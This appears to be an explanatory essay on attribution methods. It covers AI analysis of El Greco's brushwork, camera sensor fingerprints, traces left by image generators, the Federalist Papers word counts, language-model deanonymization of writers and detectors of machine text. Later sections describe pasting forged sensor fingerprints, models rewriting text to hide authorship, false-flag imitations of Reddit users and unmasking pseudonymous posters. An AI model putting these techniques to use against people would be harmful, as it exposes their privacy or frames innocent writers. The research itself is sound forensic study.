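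They then applied the method to El Greco's *Baptism of Christ*, which he still had when he died in 1614 and which reached its buyer about a decade later. Art historians have generally thought that his son Jorge Manuel and other assistants finished it. The team compared 55 regions, which fell into four groups. One covered Christ's legs and the rocks at the bottom, near where a later painter is known to have altered the landscape. The other three roughly matched areas that historians had attributed to different hands, but there were many links between these groups.

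Van Horn and colleagues measure this separation with *modularity*, which is 0 when a network has no distinct groups and rises towards 1 as it splits into many separate ones. The *Baptism* scored 0.34, compared with 0.88 for the student paintings and 0.23 for *Christ on the Cross with Landscape*, which scholars attribute to El Greco alone. The researchers suggest that El Greco may have painted most of the *Baptism* himself, perhaps with different brushes or in a style that changed as his health declined.

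The comparison with the students exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the highest possible modularity depends on the number of groups. Four equal groups with no links between them would reach only 0.75, though 0.34 is still well below that. A bigger problem is that Jorge Manuel probably painted more like his father than one student painted like another. Richard Taylor, a physicist at the University of Oregon, makes a similar point about workshop training in Scientific American's *Did AI just solve the mystery of one of El Greco’s most*. If the network can't distinguish two closely trained painters, it will attribute their work to a single hand. In the same article, Mark Hamilton, a visiting researcher at MIT, objects that the team trained and evaluated the method on the same small set of student paintings and never validated it on old ones. The scans of the *Baptism* also had half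 the resolution of those of the lilies.

### Who labelled the reference set

For old paintings, accuracy usually means agreement with art historians, because they supplied the labels. Langmead and colleagues discuss an extreme case, a 2009 dissertation by Adrian Ryan that set out to reproduce the scholar John Beazley's attributions of Greek vases. A program that matched all of Beazley's attributions would have scored perfectly, even if some of them were wrong.

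Those labels also change. In March 2026 the Rijksmuseum again attributed *Vision of Zacharias in the Temple* to Rembrandt, after experts in 1960 had attributed it to a lesser associate (Otis, 2026, *The Art and Science of Reattributing a Rembrandt*). In November a specialist argued that *The Love Letter* and *The Glass of Wine* are not by Vermeer (Bailey, 2026, *Vermeer expert casts doubt on authenticity of two paintings*). If that is right, any model trained on the accepted Vermeers was trained partly on someone else's work.

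Because these models learn from experts' attributions, it is awkward to use them to overrule the experts. In 2021 Art Recognition gave a probability of 91.78% that Rubens did not paint *Samson and Delilah*, in London's National Gallery. Some scholars had already doubted the picture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Peter Paul Rubens Really Paint 'Samson and Delilah'?* notes, but the gallery says that no Rubens specialist has. If specialists' judgements are good enough to train the model, they should also count as evidence about this picture. Using the model to challenge them isn't completely circular, because a reference set that is mostly right can still reveal a painting that doesn't match the rest. But this picture could also differ because of its condition, its date or an assistant's contribution.

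Forgers sometimes confess, as van Meegeren did, so Langmead and colleagues go a little too far in calling the question of who painted a given part of a picture "ultimately, unverifiable". Popovici has tested her company's models on many pictures by Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger who went to prison for fraud, and told Holland that "everything came out as fake". This is a better check than agreement with experts, because the correct answer comes from outside art history. But it doesn't show how often the models reject genuine paintings, and a model that rejected every painting would have done just as well.

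## Tracing an image to the camera or generator that made it

Researchers who study photographs don't need experts to label their reference sets, because they can take pictures with a known camera and check whether a test identifies it. Such a test can link a photograph to a particular phone, but not to the person who was holding it.

The standard method relies on flaws in the sensor, the grid of millions of light-sensitive pixels inside a digital camera. Tiny manufacturing imperfections make some pixels respond a little more strongly to light than others, and these differences stay the same from one picture to the next. Forensic scientists call the pattern *photo-response non-uniformity*, or PRNU. A recorded image is roughly

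I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

where I₀ is the image a perfect sensor would record, K is the pattern and Θ is all other noise. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If K is 0.01 for some pixel, it reads 202 where it should read 200, but only 50.5 where it should read 50, so the pattern is strongest in the bright parts of a picture. Nobody put it there on purpose, and manufacturers have no reason to make it alike in different cameras.

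### Matching a photograph to a sensor

Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan introduced the method in papers of 2005 and 2006. The examiner first collects pictures from the suspected camera, preferably bright and featureless ones, such as shots of a clear sky. Software removes the noise from each picture, and the examiner subtracts this cleaned version from the original. What remains is the residual, W, which contains the sensor pattern, random noise and some scraps of the scene. The noise and the scraps change from picture to picture, so averaging many residuals cancels most of them and leaves an estimate of K. The usual formula gives more weight to bright pixels:

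K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

where the sums run over the pictures. This estimate is the camera's *fingerprint*.

The examiner then computes the residual of the questioned picture and measures its correlation, ρ, with the fingerprint multiplied by the picture itself. Somebody may have cropped the picture, so the software tries the fingerprint in every possible position. The score, called *peak-to-correlation energy* or PCE, compares the best position with the rest:

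PCE = ρ² at the peak / average ρ² away from the peak

If the picture came from a different camera, no position should stand out much. Examiners usually declare a match when the peak-to-correlation energy is above 60, meaning the correlation at the peak is at least nearly eight times its typical size elsewhere.

In an early test, Lukáš and colleagues picked the right camera out of nine for several thousand pictures without error, even though two of the cameras were the same model. They could also identify the camera after JPEG compression or resizing. But the test was closed-set, meaning that every picture came from one of the nine cameras. In a criminal case, the camera that took the picture may not be among those seized, so the examiner needs to know how often a wrong camera scores above the threshold for a match.

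*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) covered more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. The test detected 97.6% of true matches at a threshold of 60. Later papers give different false acceptance rates. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) gives 1 in 100,000, and *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (Butora and Bas, 2024) gives 2.4 in 100,000.

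Either way, a match had a likelihood ratio of at least 40,000, far higher than anything available for brushwork. A match would be nearly conclusive if the police already had good reason to suspect the phone. But a search of a database of a million fingerprints should produce between 10 and 24 false matches, plus the true one if it was there.

### Phones that share a fingerprint

These figures depend on the fingerprints of different sensors being unrelated. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, checked this on more than 33,000 Flickr photographs from 45 phone models and 25 camera models. They compared the fingerprint of each user's device with pictures that other people had taken with the same model. Many models produced almost no false matches at the threshold of 60, but some produced a lot. The table shows some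 of the results, with the highest likelihood ratio a match could have if the test never missed a true match.

| Model | False matches | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 28.6% | 3.5 |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 (12 megapixels) | 18.1% | 5.5 |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| iPhone 11 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

A match therefore doesn't help tell one X-T30 from another, and for the Huawei and the Samsung the likelihood ratio is below the 8 that Royall requires for strong evidence. These ratios apply when the other possible source is a camera of the same model. If the only other suspect owned a Canon, a match with a Galaxy S10 could still be good evidence that the S10 took the image.

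The rates are rough because some models had very few users. The P20 Pro had two and the Fujifilm X-T30 had five, and the false matches on the iPhone 11 Pro involved only three people. These three were probably not sharing a phone, since the location tags on their pictures were far apart. Serial numbers in the image files confirmed that the X-T30 cameras were different.

Raising the threshold doesn't help, because wrong cameras often scored higher than the right camera typically does. Iuliani and colleagues suspected the software in modern phones, which may merge several exposures, remove noise and blur the background before saving a picture. If the software adds a pattern, every phone that runs it will share that pattern. But the researchers could not find one cause that explained all the affected models. Amped Software's *Is PRNU camera identification still reliable* (2020) advised examiners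 to run a separate check in each case, using pictures from other devices of the same model.

Researchers have since explained some of the false matches. On the iPhone 11 Pro, portrait mode caused them by blurring the background and then adding artificial noise so that the blur looks natural. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found that the noise comes from a fixed pattern, which depends on the iPhone model and software version but not on the individual phone. When they excluded the affected parts of each picture and raised the threshold to 160, only one error remained among the three users. They did not get perfect separation on the newer iPhone 12 mini and iPhone 15.

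The Leica Q2's false matches, at 38%, had a different cause. Butora and Bas looked at seven sources of Leica pictures and noticed that the five with false matches had all used Adobe's Lightroom or Photoshop. They put a blank image through the software and got back a faint pattern that repeats every 128 pixels. Adobe told them that it adds the pattern to prevent visible bands in smooth areas. Subtracting an estimate of the pattern removed the false matches. Pictures from two Nikon models also match falsely, but they contain no such pattern, and the cause is still unknown.

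Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, describe a diagonal pattern in images from several Galaxy phones sold outside the United States. Images from two sensors in the same phone had the same pattern, so it can't come from the sensor. Raw files, which bypass the phone's usual processing, don't contain it. A fingerprint of one Galaxy S10, made from raw files, gave no false matches and matched 94% of the phone's ordinary pictures. Most of the misses were pictures that the phone had assembled from several exposures, which shifted parts of the image by a few pixels so that the fingerprint no longer lined up.

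An examiner can use this remedy only with the phone in hand, and Samsung's mid-range A5 series doesn't save raw files. The Galaxy S10 figure in the table also remains unexplained, because Iuliani and colleagues tested American S10s, which have different chips and don't share the diagonal pattern.

### Subtracting what the phones have in common

*A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove shared patterns without working out where each one came from. The method compares a picture with several phones of the same model and software version, then takes the score for one phone and subtracts the average score for the others.

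Suppose a picture scores 1,700 against the phone that took it and 1,500 against each of three others. A second picture, with less of the shared pattern, scores 300 against its own phone and 100 against each of the rest. No single threshold works for both pictures, because the wrong phones score higher for the first than the right phone does for the second. But for both pictures, the right phone scores 200 above the average of the others.

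Loison and colleagues tried this on 30 recent phones. At a threshold that allowed 5% false matches, the ordinary score found 11.2% of the true matches for the iPhone 17 Pro Max on one version of its software, while the adjusted score found 93.8%. The gain was smaller for Google's Pixel 10 Pro, from 50.8% to 60%. The iPhone result suggests that the phone's software mostly hides the sensor pattern rather than destroying it.

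Even the best of these results gives a likelihood ratio of only about 19, because 5% is a very high false positive rate. Loison and colleagues chose that rate because they had at most six phones of any one kind, too few to measure a much lower one.

Their method also assumes that the right phone is among the candidates. In the first example above, a wrong phone gets an adjusted score of about −67 because the right phone's score of 1,700 raises the average that is subtracted from the wrong phone's score. Without the right phone in the comparison, each wrong one would score 0 and be closer to a false match. The reported rates therefore apply only to closed-set comparisons, where the right phone is one of the candidates. The researchers say the method isn't ready for casework.

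### Images that no camera took

An AI-generated image has no sensor pattern, but the generator may leave regular traces. Many generators work on a small grid of numbers, which a decoder enlarges into a full-size picture. This enlargement can leave a trace. For example, if you double the width of an image by inserting the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels between them, every second pixel is exactly predictable from the pixels beside it. Real decoders use more complicated rules, but they can still produce faint correlations that repeat at fixed intervals. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different lengths, shows this repetition as peaks.

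A detector can look for these peaks or average the residuals of many generated images into a fingerprint, as with a camera. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) reports that Marra and colleagues used such fingerprints in 2019 for generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The area under the curve was 0.990 for one network and 0.998 for another. A value of 0.990 means that if one image is picked at random from the generator and one from elsewhere, the generator's image scores higher 99% of the time, but it doesn't give the false positive rate at any particular threshold.

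Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many steps, are harder to recognise. Corvi and colleagues found in 2023 that most of them still leave repeating patterns, though fainter ones. The published spectra average the residuals of 1,000 images per model, but an examiner may have only one image. When Corvi's team trained a classifier to name the generator and included cropped and resized images, the results were mixed.

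A classifier trained to separate real images from generated ones may rely on a quirk of the decoders in its training set. A new generator with a different decoder may not share that quirk, so the classifier may fail on it despite being accurate on familiar generators. Regular patterns aren't unique to generated images. Klier and Baier found weak ones, similar to those of diffusion models, in pictures from a Huawei P20 Pro.

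A fingerprint of a known generator can fail to identify its images if the user asks for a different image size. Klier and Baier made fingerprints for ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 and tested them on 150 generated images. The median score was about 549,000 for ChatGPT and 61,000 for Firefly when the resolution matched, but fell to 34 and 32 when it didn't, about the same as for ordinary phone photographs. The generator starts from a grid of a different shape at each resolution, so an image at one size isn't just a crop of an image at another. An examiner would therefore need a reference set for every size the generator offers, and new sets whenever the company changed the model.

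### What happens after the image is made

Most images that reach an examiner have already been through a messaging app or a website, which may have resized or compressed them. Resizing changes the spacing of a repeating pattern and can blur it away. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which contains most of the sensor noise and the traces of enlargement. It can also add its own pattern in blocks of eight by eight pixels.

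The damage depends on the strength of the trace. The noise that Apple adds in portrait mode is fairly robust. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues sent 48 portrait pictures through WhatsApp, which in its default mode cut them from 12 megapixels to 2, and could still tell all of them from ordinary pictures. Accuracy started to drop when they reduced the width and height to a quarter and then compressed the result. Their detector searched for an exact, known pattern that is stronger than a sensor's. The unknown traces of an unfamiliar generator would probably be easier to lose.

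Cropping an image can make source identification more or less accurate. When Klier and Baier compared generated images with the fingerprints of 22 phones, every ChatGPT image scored above 60 against every phone, as did 61% of the Firefly comparisons. An examiner following the standard procedure would have concluded that a real phone had taken these images. The false matches came from an anomaly in the corner of the generated images, and they all disappeared when Klier and Baier used only the central 512 by 512 pixels. The dataset was small and the phones were old, so the percentages may not hold for other generators and newer phones.

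The generated images still matched their generators after cropping, but a phone photograph might not match its phone after the same crop. The score for a weak pattern spread evenly over the picture is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, and this crop keeps about one in 46 pixels of a 12-megapixel photograph. A genuine match that scored 1,000 before cropping would score about 22 afterward, well below the threshold.

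Someone could also create a false match on purpose. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen's *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* considers an attacker who estimates a camera's fingerprint from a set of its pictures and pastes it onto an image from another camera, and develops methods to detect the forgery. Getting the pictures needn't be hard, since Iuliani and colleagues made each of their fingerprints from 20 to 35 images on a public website. An even simpler method for an AI-generated image is to display it on a good screen and photograph it with a phone. The sensor pattern would then be genuine, and a match would correctly identify the phone, even though the scene in the image never existed.

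## Who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers

Once a newspaper has set an essay in type, the author's handwriting is gone and only the words remain as evidence of who wrote it, since a text has nothing like a camera's sensor pattern. *Stylometry* is the practice of identifying who wrote a text or program code by measuring habits of style. Its best-known case is *The Federalist*, a series of essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution.

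Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written twelve of the essays, Nos. 49–58, 62 and 63. According to Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, Hamilton gave his lawyer a list of who had written each essay on the day before his fatal duel in 1804, and Madison contradicted it in an 1818 edition. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, suggest that the two men were slow to come forward because the essays sometimes argued against positions they had since adopted. By the 1960s historians mostly favoured Madison, but they had much the same documents as earlier historians who had favoured Hamilton.

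### Words that writers hardly notice

The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace had to distinguish between Hamilton and Madison, who wrote in similar styles. In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague had counted sentence lengths in the undisputed essays and found averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. The two men's vocabulary differs more, but the frequency of many words depends on the subject. Either man would use "war" often in an essay on the army and seldom in one on voting.

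Mosteller and Wallace therefore relied mainly on *function words*, such as "by", "of", "to" and "upon", which hold a sentence together and have little meaning of their own. Writers use them without much thought whatever the subject, so they play the same role as Morelli's earlobes. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that stylometry has no agreed list of them. Mosteller and Wallace found that some words that look suitable, such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, are risky because their rates also change with the topic. They started with 165 candidate words and kept 30.

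The best of these was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about one-sixth of a time. An essay of 2,000 words should therefore contain about six if Hamilton wrote it and a third of one if Madison did. The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that an author uses the word at a fixed average rate:

P(x) = mˣ e⁻ᵐ / x!

where m is the expected count and x the actual one. If the essay contains no "upon" at all, the probability of that is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−1/3), or 72%, for Madison. The likelihood ratio is 289 to 1 in favour of Madison. Each "upon" in the essay then multiplies the odds for Hamilton by 18, the ratio of the two rates. One "upon" leaves the ratio at 16 to 1 for Madison, and two make it about even.

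### Authors who vary their habits

A ratio of 289 is suspiciously large for the absence of one word. A Hamilton essay without "upon" is very unlikely under the Poisson model, but the model assumes that a writer uses a word at a fixed rate, and writers don't. When Mosteller and Wallace divided Hamilton's essays into blocks of about 200 words, the model fitted "an" and "any" well but fitted "his" badly. "His" was absent from more blocks than the model predicted and very frequent in a few.

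They preferred the *negative binomial* distribution, which allows an author's rate to change from one piece of writing to the next. It has a second parameter, κ, and the smaller κ is, the more the rate varies. The probability of a count of zero becomes

P(0) = (1 + m/κ)^(−κ)

For Hamilton's "upon", Mosteller and Wallace estimated κ at 4.2. Using that value for both authors gives these likelihood ratios for a 2,000-word essay:

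| Times "upon" occurs | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 to 1 for Madison | 30 to 1 for Madison |
| 1 | 16 to 1 for Madison | 4 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | 1.1 to 1 for Hamilton | 2 to 1 for Hamilton |
| 3 | 20 to 1 for Hamilton | 17 to 1 for Hamilton |

This probably exaggerates the size of the difference somewhat, though not its direction, because the estimate of κ comes from short blocks and an author's rate may vary less between whole essays. The effect is largest when a rare word appears unusually often. In No. 39, which Madison certainly wrote, the word "according" alone gave odds of about 14,000 to 1 for him under the Poisson model but only 12 to 1 under the negative binomial.

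Mosteller and Wallace estimated how often Hamilton and Madison each used all 30 words, based on about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, then multiplied the likelihood ratios together. A group of very common words, including "to", "this", "there" and "on", distinguished the two men best, though Mosteller and Wallace had expected rare, distinctive words like "whilst" to do so.

### How far to believe the odds

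The analysis favored Madison as the author of all twelve disputed essays. Under the negative binomial model, the odds for ten of them ranged from about 500,000 to 1 for No. 49 to 3 billion to 1 for No. 51. The odds were lower for No. 56, at about 6,000 to 1, and No. 55, at 330 to 1. These figures use one of several sets of prior assumptions that gave similar results. The Poisson model would have put the odds for No. 51 at more than 300 trillion to 1.

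Mosteller and Wallace then reduced these odds, because they estimated that a shortcut in their calculations had inflated the logarithm of the odds by about 15% and that treating the words as independent had inflated it by about 9%. Correcting the logarithm shrinks large odds a great deal, so the 3 billion for No. 51 would fall to something like 20 million. The final odds were 800 to 1 for No. 56 and 80 to 1 for No. 55. They called the evidence for No. 55 weak, although 80 is ten times Royall's threshold for strong evidence. Their caution makes sense for a reader with firm views, since someone who began at 99 to 1 for Hamilton would still think him slightly more likely than Madison.

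Even the reduced odds depend on the model being right. Mosteller and Wallace warn of "outrageous events" outside the model, such as a blunder in the calculations or a Hamilton draft that Madison heavily rewrote, and say that odds of even thousands to one may be a bit extreme. A small chance of such an event limits the odds that counting words can establish. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that one happened, and it would leave the two men equally likely to have written the paper, the odds for No. 51 can't exceed about 1,000 to 1, however many millions the model gives, while those for No. 55 fall only from 80 to 1 to about 74 to 1.

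Editors can also change the evidence. The newspaper version of No. 58 contains an "upon" that is missing from the book edition used for the word counts. Restoring it cuts the odds in favor of Madison by a factor of about 16, but they remain several million to one.

Mosteller and Wallace tested the method on 98 essays and parts of essays of known authorship and got the right author every time. This is a fairly weak test, because the word rates came from the same texts. In a simpler analysis, they chose and weighted words using half of the known texts, then tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second, but their scores still didn't overlap. This analysis slightly favoured Hamilton as the author of No. 55.

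Later work has not settled who wrote No. 55. Jeong and Rockova report that *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship* (2019), whose method selects words automatically, assigns all twelve essays to Madison. But when they processed one list of 145 function words in five ways, the probability that Madison wrote No. 55 ranged from 16% to 83%. *The Authorship of Federalist 55*, an article on an advocacy website, cites a 1995 analysis that assigned the essay to Madison with one word list and to Hamilton with another.

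No. 55's low odds don't show that the two men wrote it together. The article concludes that they did because the odds are lower than the average for three essays known to be joint work. But Mosteller and Wallace point out that No. 55 has few of the words that distinguish the two men, so its low odds may reflect a lack of evidence. The article is right, though, that their method did not allow for joint authorship.

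### More candidates and shorter texts

The *Federalist* problem was easy in most respects. There were only two candidates, and both left plenty of known writing, much of it from the same series of essays. The main difficulty was that their styles were similar, and Mosteller and Wallace expected most two-author problems to be easier.

A likelihood ratio strong enough to decide between two candidates may be too weak to identify the writer among many. Suppose the word counts favour one writer by 80 to 1 over each of 999 others, and all 1,000 were equally likely beforehand. The favourite then has a probability of only about 7%. Accuracy also falls as the list of candidates grows, even for random guessing. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three language models was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with 15, while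 random guessing would score 33.3% and 6.7%. The models did little better than guessing because they had seen only labels for the authors and no samples of their writing.

Each word provides weaker evidence in a shorter text. Under the Poisson model, the absence of "upon" from 200 words gives a ratio of only 1.8 in favour of Madison, compared with 289 for 2,000 words. A change of subject or genre also weakens the evidence. For both Hamilton and Madison, the text whose author Mosteller and Wallace's method identified least clearly came from outside *The Federalist*.

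Jeong and Rockova measured how words that depend on an essay's subject affect attribution. They trained classifiers on the 65 essays known to be by Hamilton or Madison alone, leaving out one essay at a time and testing on it. Their best method made no errors with function words alone, but it misclassified 9% of the essays with the full vocabulary and 40% with the common function words removed. Always answering "Hamilton" would have been wrong for only 22%. Nine of the ten combinations of methods they compared did best on function words alone. Without the common function words, the error rates of the ten ranged from 11% to 94%.

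Some language models can now name a text's author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access or writing samples. Their private material included 15,136 anonymous peer reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers for a 2020 machine-learning conference. One of the researchers could use the reviews because he had helped run the conference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of them.

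Giving the model a public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model achieved about nine-tenths of that. Here too, accuracy was higher on longer texts. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. However, there were only about 30 stories in each group, and the longer ones may have had better-known authors.

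### Style and content

Mosteller and Wallace tried to exclude an essay's subject matter from their analysis, but an investigator who only wants a name can use that too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) use language models to extract identifying facts from pseudonymous posts, search for profiles with similar facts and compare the closest matches. With internet access, their system re-identified users of the forum Hacker News at high precision. Because the method relies on content, it would work on someone whose prose had no distinctive style, provided they had mentioned enough about their life.

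The single-text results of Desai and colleagues mix evidence from content and style. In one case, Fable 5.2 identified a reviewer for a *Nature* journal from two clues in the content, the words "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and a specialist's reading of an economic paradox, and two in the style, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. In a set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of the rest.

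To see how far content alone would go, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language processing and asked another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem. Given only five keywords, it named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76%. The increase from 53% to 76% doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the full text also contains more detail about the research. The experiment shows that much of the model's success required no knowledge of how anyone writes.

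The distinction matters when the rival candidates are close colleagues. Two people who work on the same problem will discuss the same literature, just as a master and his assistant will paint the same composition. Content can narrow the candidates to people in their laboratory, but choosing between the two requires a difference in style or in what each of them knows.

Another advantage of function-word methods is that anyone can inspect the reference set. A language model's reference set is whatever it retained from its training data, which outsiders can't examine. Desai and colleagues found a rough substitute by asking each model to rate its familiarity with a person. Fable 5.2 named none of the conference reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar but was right for 76% of reviews by those it rated as very familiar. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 2% of comments from accounts with no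 other activity in the same forum over the previous year and 69% of those from accounts with more than 500 posts there.

A model may therefore name the wrong author because it has never encountered the true one. Its reported confidence helps somewhat in spotting such errors. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence on recently published texts, it was right 87% of the time, though that figure could be lower for a collection with more obscure authors.

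### Disguise and imitation

Hamilton and Madison wrote under a pseudonym, but they had no reason to disguise their use of function words such as "upon". These words are good evidence of authorship because writers don't usually pay attention to them, and they become much weaker evidence when a writer does. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt reported in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012) that when people with no training deliberately altered their style or imitated someone else's, the accuracy of standard methods fell to about chance.

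A writer can also have a language model disguise their writing. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning, then tested whether models could still name the author. For a set of private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because a paper's subject and references survive the rewriting. Authors very familiar to the model were also hard to disguise. Of 34 stories by such authors, Opus 5.5 named the writer of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

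Imitation is more dangerous than disguise because it can lead an examiner to an innocent person. A *false flag* is a trace planted to make a product look as if someone else had made it. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked it who had written them. Of the 166 users whom the model rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it named 45% as the writer of at least one of their two fakes. The same model wrote and judged the fakes, so they might not fool another model or a person who knew the user well.

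## Telling machine-written text from human text

Readers may care more about whether a person wrote a text than about which person did. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Anthropic's Claude whether AI had written it, and that many people mocked the magazine for this. The accusation did not stand. Schools, journals and conferences more often use programs called detectors. Some measure how predictable a text is, and others learn from labelled examples.

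### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model goes through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the actual tokens were. For a text of L tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

If a language model gave each token in a text a probability of 1/10, the text's perplexity would be 10. Models write by choosing high-probability tokens, so machine text tends to have a lower perplexity than human text.

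The prompt can upset this pattern. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had an unusually high perplexity, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together, and a detector that doesn't know about the prompt would attribute the text to a human. Their method, Binoculars, therefore uses a second model to estimate how improbable any text on the subject would be:

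score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p_B(v) log p_A(v)

Model A is also used to compute the perplexity, B is a similar model, and v ranges over all possible tokens at position i. The score compares the words in the text with the words B would have generated, using A's probabilities for both.

Suppose a text has ten words and only two are possible at each position, a common one and a rare one. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and model B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The log cross-perplexity is −(0.6 log 0.8 + 0.4 log 0.2), or 0.78. A text with eight common words has a log perplexity of 0.50, which divided by 0.78 gives a score of 0.64. A text with five has a log perplexity of 0.92 and a score of 1.18. Hans and colleagues attribute a text to a machine if it scores below 0.901, so they would flag the first text but not the second. The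 capybara text had a log perplexity of 2.20 but scored only 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity, the average for B's choices, was about 3.0.

The detector Binoculars identified more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. But a low score, which Binoculars treats as a sign of machine writing, only shows that a similar model could easily have produced the text. The United States Constitution scores a low 0.76 because models have largely memorized it. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and Binoculars classified three as machine-written.

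The method has also become less effective. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Binoculars and three other free detectors each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. This task was harder than the original one because the rewrites kept the content of a human abstract.

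### Learning from examples

Trained classifiers do better. Nakajima and Mizuno fine-tuned a small language model to distinguish 3,164 human abstracts from machine rewrites of them, one per abstract. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate collection of human abstracts. When the same model version produced the training and test rewrites, the classifier typically caught 99.9% of the test rewrites.

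The commercial detector Pangram is also a trained classifier. Its maker, also called Pangram, says ordinary training gave about 99% accuracy. To improve on this, the company runs the detector on large collections of human text, adds the texts it mistakes for machine-written ones to the training set, and retrains, repeating the cycle several times.

General-purpose language models can now match specially trained detectors. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Such models can also explain their verdicts, but the explanations show that they sometimes rely on poor evidence. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first language models. When it made this argument about AI-written prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy in identifying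 who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between machine text and human text. TV is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if machines and people are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

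A detector with a given threshold flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Taking all thresholds together gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where AUROC is the area under the curve, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, not much better than the 0.5 of random guessing. If TV is 0.8, the limit is 0.98. That sounds excellent, but a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could still catch at most 81% of machine texts.

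Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder because better models would write more like people. As evidence, they showed that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, were closer to human text on a rough measure of distance. So far this prediction looks too pessimistic. A detector that catches 97% of machine texts and flags almost no human ones implies a total variation distance of about 0.97 for the texts in that test. One likely reason is that companies train their models to be useful assistants, not to reproduce the full variety of human writing. A model trained specifically to imitate a group of writers might still get much closer to human text.

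Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the distance grows when the examiner has more text from the same source. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, and the two kinds of text are otherwise alike. For one text, TV is 0.2 and the limit on AUROC is 0.68. For 25 independent texts, TV is 0.69 and the limit is 0.95. For 100, TV is 0.96 and the limit is more than 0.99. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

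In one experiment, using two texts instead of one raised the AUROC of a simple classifier from 73% to 97%. If the scores followed bell curves, two independent texts would give only about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

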